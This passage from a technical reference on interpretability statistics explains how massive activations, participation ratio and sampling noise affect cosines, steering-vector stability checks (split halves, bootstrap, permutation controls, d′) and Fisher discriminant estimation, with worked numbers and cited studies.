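The offset from the origin is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each token type and then took the mean of those averages. The length of this overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the distance from a token average to the overall mean was typically about 0.8 times the overall mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer.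 At those ratios, two token averages whose deviations from the overall mean are perpendicular to it and to each other would have cosine similarities of about 0.61 and 0.92.

Cosines between raw class means are therefore hard to interpret. Mean differences don't have this problem, because the shared part cancels. Subtracting the overall mean first is the usual remedy for class means, but it doesn't always help. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), activations for 169 demographic groups had a median cosine of about 0.90 at one middle layer. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested.

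A few coordinates can dominate in a similar way. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that certain coordinates of GPT-2's activations are extremely large. Coordinates that stay unusual across many tokens are called outlier dimensions. Massive activations, which Sun and colleagues described in 2024, are individual enormous values that occur on only a few tokens, often the first token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as largely independent of the input, so they act like a built-in constant.

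*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier appeared there.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found values both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for their token in 20 of 24 recent models. The largest value in each model ranged from little more than 100 in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Model size doesn't explain this range. Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, while the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, peaked at 1,512. The length of a steering vector or estimation error therefore means little until we compare it with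 the typical size of activations in the same model and layer.

One such coordinate can dominate the cosine between two activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 7,968 on a token whose median coordinate magnitude was 13.9. If the other 1,535 coordinates follow a roughly normal distribution, the peak makes up about 99% of the activation's squared length. Two activations that share this peak have a cosine of about 0.99, regardless of what else they encode.

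A very large activation on one token can also distort a mean. Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all tokens of each text, and the first token always has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate. That token adds 800 to the coordinate's average in ten-token texts and about 667 in twelve-token texts. If one class has ten-token texts and the other twelve-token texts, the class means differ by about 133 in that coordinate purely because of length. More data wouldn't remove this difference, but leaving out the first token usually would.

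Massive activations probably also explain why one component holds 90% of the variance in some middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proved that one singular value dominates when the first token's activation is much longer than the others, and found that the two effects appeared at the same layers in six models. Li and Subramani also found that the collapse coincided with very large values, about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A participation ratio near 1 may therefore reflect a handful of tokens more than the rest of the data.

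### How large a cosine arises by chance

The participation ratio gives a simple rule for comparing vectors. Suppose x and y are independent noise vectors with mean zero and the same covariance Σ.

- Their dot product averages zero and has variance tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
- The squared length of each averages tr(Σ), the sum of the eigenvalues.

The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths. If the lengths don't vary much, its variance is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)², which is 1/PR. Hence

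spread of chance cosines ≈ 1/√PR

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d when all dimensions have equal variance. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes that when the dimensions have unequal variances, the variance of the cosine similarity tends to be larger than 1/d, and the inverse of that variance gives an effective dimensionality.

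| Participation ratio | Spread of chance cosines | Range that covers about 95% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.03 |
| 400 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 40 | 0.16 | ±0.31 |
| 10 | 0.32 | ±0.6 |

With 4,096 equal dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from zero. With a participation ratio of 40, noise alone gives a cosine at least that far from zero about one time in five, so a cosine of 0.2 between two concept vectors may be due to chance.

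Collecting more examples doesn't narrow the range for the noise itself, because the error of a class mean has covariance Σ/n and n cancels when we divide by the lengths. More examples help only by making the noise a smaller part of each estimated vector.

Vectors that share data need a stricter standard. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral mean from the means of two concept classes of the same size. The error in the neutral mean enters both difference vectors, so their noise has an expected cosine of about 0.5, whatever the participation ratio. If noise makes up half of each vector's squared length and the true differences are perpendicular, the estimated vectors have a cosine of about 0.25. Using separate neutral examples for each concept avoids this shared error.

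*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that adjacent layers of several models tend to add opposing vectors to the residual stream, with cosines averaging about −0.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, a cosine of −0.1 would be a six-sigma event if the vectors varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions. But a typical case of opposition was only about a three-sigma event when compared with vectors drawn independently from each layer's actual outputs. That is still unlikely to be chance, but a weaker effect could easily look significant if all dimensions were wrongly assumed to be equal.

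A low participation ratio also makes the length correction from the previous section less reliable. In the running example, the correction was accurate to within 4% with 50 examples per class. If the total variance were the same but the participation ratio were 40, the corrected length could easily be anywhere from 5 to 10, when the true length is 8.

### Why width still helps

Activations concentrate their variance in far fewer than d dimensions, but wider models still seem to represent abstract concepts more cleanly. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, then tested the probes on emotions that weren't in the training data. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. Width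 itself may not be the cause, since wider models also tend to have more parameters and the comparison spans several model families.

Theory gives one reason why width could matter. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how far this can go. In their framework, each feature j has a strength zⱼ and a representation vector aⱼ, and the activation is the sum of all the zⱼaⱼ. A probe vector bᵢ tries to recover the strength of feature i, and its score is

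bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small if few features are active at once and each has little overlap with the probe.

Suppose there are m features and at most k are active in any text. Garg and colleagues proved that, up to constants that depend on the acceptable error, k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly and at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. Non-linear decoding needs only about k·log(m/k). In the k² log m construction, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of features that fit, but letting twice as many features be active at once requires about four times as many dimensions.

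These bounds cover the worst combination of active features, and typical interference is smaller. With 100 other features active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, random overlaps of about 0.016 mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.16. If the overlaps all had the same sign, the error would be about 1.6, larger than the feature itself. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover individual features from activations, also rely on few features being active at once.

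Garg and colleagues also showed that each representation vector needs to be nearly perpendicular only to the probe vectors of the other features, not to their representation vectors. A cosine well above chance between two representation vectors therefore doesn't show that a model confuses the two concepts, since separate probes may still read both accurately.

Activations with a participation ratio of 40 can encode more than 40 concepts. The cloud with one dominant axis has a ratio of 26, but a probe could read a concept almost perfectly from any of the other 4,095 axes, as long as the concept's two classes are several units apart. In real models, Li and Subramani found that linear probes for English grammatical features, such as tense and number, stayed about 90% accurate or better at nearly every depth, even in those whose middle layers had collapsed onto one component. Steering was less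 effective in the collapsed layers.

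## Measuring how stable an estimated vector is

The formulas so far compare an estimated vector with the true mean difference, which nobody can observe. Researchers can only compare estimates with one another, such as by recomputing the vector from different examples. These comparisons are easy to misread because two estimates that share data agree to some extent even when both are pure noise. Formulas and worked numbers here without a cited source are calculations for this reference.

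### How quickly steering vectors settle

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tracked how steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat change as the number of examples grows. Braun used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One tests for short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the answer that doesn't, and recorded the activation at layer 13 each time. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations.

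For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, 25 at each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

These cosines are somewhat too high as measures of accuracy, because the reference includes each subset's pairs and therefore their noise. If the two classes had identical means, every vector would be pure noise, but a subset of m pairs would still have a cosine of about √(m/500) with the reference, or 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150.

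If there is some signal, the expected value is

cos²(subset, reference) ≈ (1 + n₀/500) / (1 + n₀/m)

where n₀ is again the number of pairs at which signal and noise are equal. Solving for n₀ and using the earlier formula, cos² ≈ n/(n + n₀), gives the cosine with the true direction.

| Observed cosine, 100 pairs against 500 | 100-pair vector with the truth | 500-pair vector with the truth |
|---|---|---|
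| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Braun's main result therefore holds up fairly well. An observed cosine of 0.90 implies an n₀ of about 31 and a cosine of about 0.87 with the true vector. The correction matters much more for behaviours that converge slowly. Drawing the subsets from pairs not used for the reference would avoid the problem, because the cosine would then average zero for pure noise.

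Sharing examples between trials also makes the vectors look more stable than they are. As the subsets approach 500 pairs, every trial uses nearly the same data, so the vectors agree however noisy they are. This overlap probably raised the cosines reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the workshop paper that preceded the thesis. In that paper, vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99. Vectors from two separate sets of 200 pairs would agree that closely only if n₀ were about 2, far below 31.

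How fast a vector settles depends on how similar the pair differences are. Braun's thesis measures this as directional agreement, the average cosine between a single pair's difference and the steering vector. In the noise model, an agreement of a corresponds to

n₀ ≈ 1/a² − 1

With an agreement of 0.5, n₀ is 3, and 20 pairs give an estimate whose cosine with the true vector is 0.93. With an agreement of 0.1, n₀ is 99, and even 250 pairs give a cosine of only 0.85. Braun found that vectors converged faster for behaviours with higher agreement, as this arithmetic implies. Braun also found that these behaviours were easier to steer, which does not follow from the arithmetic.

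Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same link in six newer models, with correlations between agreement and steerability of 0.63 to 0.82. Directional agreement is also fairly safe to compute on the training pairs. Each pair contributes to the vector it is compared with, but for pure noise this produces an agreement of only 1/√n, or 0.06 with 250 pairs.

### Split halves

The simplest way to avoid shared data is to split the dataset:

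1. Divide the examples at random into two halves. Keep examples with the same topic, template or source text in the same half, since their shared peculiarities would otherwise look like signal.
2. Compute a vector from each half and take the cosine between the two.
3. Repeat with many random splits and call the average cosine r.

For pure noise, r is zero on average. Otherwise it is about n/(n + 2n₀), because each half has only n/2 examples. Substituting this into the cosine formula gives

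squared cosine of the full estimate with the truth ≈ 2r/(1 + r)

Psychologists call this expression the Spearman–Brown correction and use it to predict the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves. In the earlier example with a true length of 8 and 50 examples per class, r would be 0.16, and the correction recovers the cosine of 0.53.

A small r may still be due to chance. For pure noise, the cosine from one split has a spread of 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio. Averaging over many splits of the same data reduces this spread only to about 0.7/√PR, which is 0.11 when PR is 40.

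*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to sentiment. The researchers collected 100 pairs of messages per language on 25 topics, each with one pleased and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose a layer and split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight 100 times. They tested three sizes of Gemma 4 and AfroLlama, and the table covers activations at the last token.

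| Language | Split-half cosine r across four models | Implied cosine of the 60-pair vector with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.43–0.76 |

Linear probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. In the smallest Gemma model, the mean differences from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine of only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer was 62.5% accurate. That accuracy is low, but it shows that labels can be predictable even when the mean difference is barely reproducible.

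Said and colleagues also varied which topics they used for selection and which for evaluation, and r for Yoruba in that model ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. A single value of r from fifteen topics is therefore a rough estimate, and the number of topics limits its precision more than the number of sentences does.

### The bootstrap

Splitting the dataset leaves only half the examples for each estimate. The bootstrap avoids this by drawing n examples with replacement from a dataset of size n, so some appear several times and others not at all. Researchers recompute the vector from each sample and compare it with the original.

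The usual summary, the average cosine b between the resampled vectors and the original, has the same flaw as the convergence figures. The resampled vectors inherit all the noise in the original and add about as much again. For pure noise, the squared cosine is therefore about one half, and b is about 0.71. The corrected value is

squared cosine of the full estimate with the truth ≈ 2 − 1/b²

A bootstrap cosine of 0.90 implies a cosine of about 0.87 with the true vector. But in the example with 50 examples per class, the bootstrap cosine would be 0.76 when the cosine with the true vector is only 0.53. The right baseline for that 0.76 is 0.71, the bootstrap cosine expected from pure noise. Comparing it with the spread of cosines between random directions in several thousand dimensions would make the estimate look much more stable than it is.

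Resampling, like splitting, should follow the structure of the data. If a dataset has four sentences on each topic, researchers should resample whole topics, because treating the sentences as independent would make the vector look more stable than it is.

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for chemical properties to a model that encodes molecules, written as strings of symbols, in 256 numbers. They then used the bootstrap, refitting each probe on 100 resamples of the training data. The median cosine with the original probe was close to 1 for nearly all properties, which is unsurprising given about 635,000 training molecules, or about 2,500 per dimension.

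Stability on this scale rules out sampling noise as a serious problem, but as Elabid and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the direction represents the intended property. For example, the number of heavy atoms in a molecule had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the molecule's string, and the probe directions for the two were strongly aligned. When Elabid and colleagues removed the part of the atom count that string statistics could predict, the share of variance a probe explained fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The bootstrap can't detect this confound because a resample of the same molecules has the same correlation between size and string length.

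### Permuted labels and random directions

A permutation test checks whether the class means differ. Researchers shuffle the labels B times, recompute the mean difference each time and count how many of the resulting vectors are at least as long as the original. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B). For matched pairs, they randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference instead of shuffling labels.

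A vector can pass this test easily and still be mostly noise. In the earlier case with 50 examples per class, vectors computed from shuffled labels would have lengths of 12.8, give or take 0.14, while the vector computed from the real labels would have a length of about 15.1. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference between the classes, but the estimated direction is 58 degrees from the true one.

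Researchers also compare the steering effect of a real vector with that of random vectors or vectors estimated from shuffled labels. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran both controls with vectors of equal length for seven behaviours in four models. The real vectors steered substantially better than either control. However, we would expect the average effect of the shuffled-label vectors to be near zero even if individual ones steered strongly, because they point against the real vector as often as along it.

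In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how closely such control vectors resemble the real one. They built a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 128 pairs in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with three kinds of control vector, 320 of each. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so they scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts equally. The real vector had an effect of 4.23.

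| Control vectors | Spread of their cosine with the real vector | Effect at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 2.35 |
| Random directions within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 |
| Average of the pair differences with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 |

The real vector had a larger effect than all the controls of the first two kinds, but four of the sign-flipped vectors had even larger effects. These four were noisy copies of the real vector, with cosines above 0.80 to it.

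This happens because flipping signs shortens the average without necessarily turning it. If the pair differences mostly lie along one line, so does whatever remains after the flips. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosine is roughly

A = (typical component of a pair difference along the average direction) / (typical length of a pair difference)

where "typical" means the root mean square. In this case A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out, so a larger dataset doesn't make the flipped vectors more different from the real one.

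Luo and colleagues note that this limits what the randomization test can distinguish but doesn't invalidate it. Sign-flipped vectors are a good baseline for length, because the flips shorten the average, but a poor one for steering effects after rescaling, which restores the short remainder to full strength.

Random directions have the opposite weakness, because they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector and are chosen without regard to the axes where activations vary most. Random directions within the top principal components were far more effective, so outperforming ordinary random directions shows only that a vector does more than an arbitrary change to the activations. Researchers should probably report both controls, along with their cosines with the real vector.

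### Separability on the training data

The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart two classes lie along a direction. To compute it, researchers project every activation onto the steering vector and divide the gap between the two class averages by the typical standard deviation within a class. Braun's thesis found that behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer, and that steering them moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

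Braun computed d′ on the activations that produced the vector, which inflates it. The reason is easiest to see when the true means are identical and the classes are unpaired:

- Along δ̂, the two sample means differ by the full length of δ̂. Its square averages 2·tr(Σ)/n.
- The noise in δ̂ is largest along the axes with the most variance. The variance of the activations along δ̂ is therefore about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ).

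Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

d′ from pure noise ≈ √(2·PR/n)

| Participation ratio | 50 examples per class | 128 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 900 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

On new data, all these values would be zero on average. The inflation remains even when there is real signal. In the example with 50 examples per class, d′ would be 15.1 on the training activations and 4.2 on new ones.

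Matched pairs reduce the noise. If the two members of each pair share a fraction ρ of their variance along every axis, the noise value is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), or about 0.3 when ρ is 0.9. Multiple-choice answers are an exception along the axis that separates the letters A and B. When the positive answer is A, the negative one is B, and vice versa, so subtracting one from the other doubles the letter's effect instead of cancelling it. Making A the positive answer in exactly half the pairs removes that effect from the average.

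The inflation is worse for directions found by training a classifier. Braun also projected the activations onto a Fisher discriminant trained on 500 positive and 500 negative examples, and found that even the less steerable behaviours separated completely. But this separation is not evidence of structure in the model, since there were only 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose the layer at which to steer. Researchers normally test many layers and strengths, which took 110 runs per behaviour in this study, whereas computing d′ requires no steering. They used 300 training pairs for multiple-choice questions and 128 for open-ended answers, with five behaviours in each of three models.

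On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ raised the median to 97% and took only 15 runs. For open-ended answers, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89% when activations were averaged over the response, but only 33% when they came from the response's last token.

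Hundia and colleagues measured these improvements on separate test prompts, so inflation can't have produced them. Inflation can still distort the ranking of layers, because layers differ in participation ratio. With 128 unpaired examples per class, noise alone would give a d′ of 2.5 in a layer with a participation ratio of 400 and 0.8 in one with a ratio of 40. Choosing the highest of 22 values also adds some upward bias.

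Low values of training d′ are particularly hard to interpret. For three of the behaviours, the highest d′ was about 5 to 10, and the projection onto the steering vector reliably showed whether the model had given the target answer. For survival instinct and sycophancy, the highest d′ was only 1.7 to 2.5, and the projection was little better than chance. Pure noise could produce such d′ values with 300 unpaired examples per class and a participation ratio between about 430 and 940. The vectors weren't pure noise, because steering with them changed both behaviours in most of the models, but their training d′ gives little indication of how much signal they contained.

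A better measure, which takes almost no computation, is to compute the vector from one half of the pairs and d′ from the other half, then swap the halves and average the two d′ values. Researchers need to keep the sign of the difference between the class averages, because taking its absolute value would make the result positive even for noise. Raj used a method that takes more computation, choosing layers by their steering effect on separate validation questions. The gains on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the gains on a final test set.

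### Stable vectors and unstable scores

Image researchers ran into the same problem with concept activation vectors, which they usually use to compute a score called TCAV. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small push along the vector for a concept, such as stripes, would raise the model's output for that class.

The variance of the vector falls as researchers add random examples, but *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the variance of the scores doesn't necessarily fall too. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stopped falling as the number of random examples grew. They attribute this to images for which the push has almost no effect. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so it can change when a tiny change in the vector flips the sign for one of these images.

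They therefore recommend different uses of a fixed number of random examples. To get a stable vector, researchers should use all the examples at once and take a difference of means, which had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time. To get a stable score, they should divide the examples into several groups, compute a score from each and average the scores.

The second recommendation can make the score less accurate. Suppose that with 2,000 random examples, the true effect for one image is one standard error above zero. A single run would then find the correct sign 84% of the time. If researchers split the examples into 20 groups of 100, each run would find it only 59% of the time. Averaging the 20 runs gives a stable score, but it is closer to 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect. A score that needs to be both stable and accurate should probably use the size of each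 effect as well as its sign.

### Differences that more data does not remove

None of these checks can show whether the examples share a single concept, because they only measure how the estimate would behave with more examples of the same kind. Suppose half of the pairs differ along one direction and the other half differ by the same amount along a perpendicular direction. With enough data, the estimate converges on the average of the two and its split-half cosine approaches 1, even though its cosine with either direction is only 0.71.

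Mixed concepts may explain many of the inputs that steering moves the wrong way. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering shifted about a third of test inputs away from the target behaviour (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). Each vector was estimated from 250 pairs. If n₀ is 31, such a vector has a cosine of 0.94 with the true mean difference, and if n₀ is 100, the cosine is still 0.85. Sampling noise of this size would weaken the steering slightly but could hardly reverse its effect on a third of the inputs, so for many of them the true mean difference is probably the wrong vector to steer with.

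Prompt format is another source of variation. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, although they steered about equally well on average. To judge such a cosine, we need to know what noise alone would produce. If two vectors estimate the same direction from independent data and have split-half cosines r₁ and r₂, their expected cosine is

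√[2r₁/(1 + r₁) · 2r₂/(1 + r₂)]

For two 250-pair vectors with an n₀ of 31, the expected cosine is 0.89. Most of the observed cosines are far lower, even though the vectors come from the same questions, which should if anything raise them. The formats therefore produce different mean differences, and more data would not make them match.

Braun's thesis reports that when the prompts included an instruction and omitted the answer, vectors from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. That implies an n₀ of about 1. But these vectors steered no better than the noisier ones from other prompt formats, possibly in part because an instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, including differences in wording that have little to do with the behaviour.

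An estimated vector also depends on the source of the data. Said and colleagues compared vectors from sentences that native speakers had written in Hausa and Yoruba with vectors from translated English sentences. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Noise explains some of this gap, since the human translations had the lowest split-half agreement in 14 of 15 comparisons. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that different image collections can produce vectors for the same concept that have low cosines with each other.

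A confound can make a vector look more stable than the concept would. For Yoruba sentences in AfroLlama, the vector at one layer had a split-half cosine of 0.94 when Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. Choosing the layer with the highest split-half agreement would have selected a vector that measured almost only length. The researchers therefore rejected layers where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more, though the threshold affected which layers qualified in 8 of 24 cases.

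Researchers can look for such problems by splitting the data by a known attribute as well as at random. They can compute one vector from short texts and one from long texts, or one for each topic, author or prompt format. They then compare the cosine between these vectors with the cosine between vectors from random splits of the same size. If the two cosines are similar, the check gives no sign that the attribute changes the direction. If the attribute split gives a clearly lower cosine, the dataset contains at least two different mean differences. This check misses any confound that accompanies the labels in every group. For instance, if the positive examples are always longer than the negative ones, researchers need new examples with matched lengths.

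## Covariance estimates and the probe directions built on them

A mean difference ignores how activations scatter around their class means. The Fisher discriminant and trained linear probes account for this scatter, which can make them much more accurate, but they depend on the within-class covariance Σ. A sample large enough to locate two class means can still give a very poor estimate of Σ. As before, worked numbers without a named source were calculated for this reference.

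### Why a covariance is harder to estimate than a mean

A mean has d unknowns, while a covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2, because it is symmetric. The 1,116 training statements about cities supply about 4.6 million numbers, little more than half the 8.4 million unknowns in Σ.

The trace of Σ, which the length correction uses, is still easy to estimate because the errors in the d variances largely cancel when we add them up, but the inverse of Σ is much harder to estimate.

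To estimate Σ, researchers subtract from each activation the mean of its own class and compute the covariance S of these residuals. The residuals sum to zero within each class, so the residuals from both classes span at most N − 2 dimensions, where N is the total number of examples. For the city data, S therefore has zero variance in at least 2,982 of the 4,096 dimensions, although real activations do vary there. S has no inverse, because inverting a matrix means taking the reciprocal of each eigenvalue, and some of the eigenvalues of S are zero.

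### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Collecting more examples than dimensions makes S invertible, but its inverse can still be badly wrong. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give an example with 1,000 points in 500 dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so every true eigenvalue is 1, but the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. They point out that someone who saw only these estimates might conclude that the data had a few important axes.

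The first and last eigenvectors of S are the directions in which this sample happens to vary most and least. Because there are so many directions, the largest and smallest eigenvalues are far from 1, even though the eigenvalues average about 1.

Marchenko and Pastur described the spread in 1967. If d and N grow together with a fixed ratio γ = d/N of at most 1, the eigenvalues of S fill the interval from

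λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² to λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

with density √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πγλ).

| Examples per dimension | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Reciprocal of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 3.82 | 460 |

The true reciprocal variance is 1 in every row. With two examples per dimension, inverting S gives about 12 times that value in the direction with the smallest estimated variance.

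Real activations don't have equal variances, but for Gaussian data with any covariance Σ, the ratio of estimated to true variance still ranges from λ₋ to λ₊ across directions. With two examples per dimension, S always understates the variance in some direction by a factor of about 12.

### Building the Fisher discriminant

Researchers compute the Fisher discriminant in four steps:

1. Subtract one class mean from the other to get δ̂.
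2. Compute S from the residuals.
3. Multiply to get the direction w = S⁻¹δ̂.
4. Score a new activation h by w·h, with the threshold midway between the scores of the two class means.

Step 3 divides the component of δ̂ along each eigenvector of S by the variance in that direction, so directions with high variance count for less.

Suppose the class means differ by 2 along each of two uncorrelated axes, and the within-class variance is 16 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The mean difference, (2, 2), classifies 69% of new examples correctly. The Fisher discriminant, (2/16, 2/1) or (0.125, 2), classifies 85% of them correctly. It points 41 degrees away from the true mean difference, an angle that more data wouldn't reduce.

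The same division carries sampling error in S into the discriminant. If S understates the variance along a direction by a factor of twelve, the discriminant gives that direction twelve times the weight it should have. The affected directions differ from sample to sample, so this extra weight is noise. Even if we knew both class means exactly and all the variances were equal, the estimated discriminant would have a cosine of only about √(1 − d/N) with the true one, or 0.71 with two examples per dimension.

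Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out the resulting error rate for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Let Δ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations along the best possible direction, so that Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With perfect knowledge, the error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For two classes of equal size and N > d, the error rate of the estimated discriminant approaches

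Φ( −(Δ/2) · √[Δ²/(Δ² + 4d/N)] · √(1 − d/N) )

The first square root accounts for error in estimating the means, and the second for error in estimating the covariance. When Δ = 4, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3%. With two examples per dimension, estimating only the means raises the error rate to 3.0%, estimating only the covariance raises it to 7.9%, and estimating both raises it to 9.1%.

If the classes have different sizes, the discriminant makes more errors on the smaller one. Wang and Jiang correct this by moving the threshold, which reduces the overall error rate without changing the direction.

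### Why more examples can make the discriminant worse

When N is smaller than d, people often replace the inverse with the pseudo-inverse, which takes the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the remaining directions. The resulting classifier's error rate can rise as the sample grows. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation of this rise to 1989, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that the error often peaks where the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Machine learning researchers now call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again.

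*The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) summarises Raudys and Duin's explanation of the peak, which splits the error into three parts. As N grows towards d, the estimated means improve and the discriminant can use more directions, which both reduce the error. But the smallest nonzero eigenvalues become very hard to estimate, and they have a large effect on the pseudo-inverse. Close to N = d, this third effect is larger than the other two.

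When N is below d and all the variances are equal, the covariance factor √(1 − d/N) becomes √[(N/d)(1 − N/d)]. The new factor is largest at N = d/2 and falls to zero at N = d. The table shows the error rates for d = 4,096 and Δ = 4.

| Total examples | Mean difference | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 14% | 37% |
| 2,048 | 5.1% | 21% |
| 3,686 | 3.8% | 30% |
| 4,096 | 3.7% | close to 50% |
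| 4,551 | 3.5% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 40,960 | 2.4% | 3.0% |

A researcher with 4,096 examples could greatly improve the Fisher discriminant by discarding half of them. The mean difference does better at every sample size because it doesn't require an estimate of Σ. When the variances are equal, the Fisher discriminant has no advantage to offset the noise that this estimate adds.

When the variances are unequal, the Fisher discriminant can outperform the mean difference given enough data. Suppose that with unlimited data the mean difference separates the classes by a fraction r of Δ. If we ignore errors in the means, the Fisher discriminant separates them better once N exceeds d/(1 − r²). In the two-axis example r is 0.47, and the same value in 4,096 dimensions would require about 5,300 examples. If r is 0.9, it takes about 21,600.

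### When ignoring correlations works better

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares the Fisher discriminant with the independence rule, also called naive Bayes, which ignores correlations. The independence rule divides each coordinate of δ̂ by its estimated variance, so it needs d variances and no matrix inverse.

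They proved that as d/N goes to infinity, the worst-case error rate of the Fisher discriminant with a pseudo-inverse goes to 50%, which is guessing. The independence rule can do much better, even if the number of dimensions grows far faster than the number of examples, as long as log d grows more slowly than N. Its worst-case error rate then approaches

1 − Φ( c·√K₀/(1 + K₀) )

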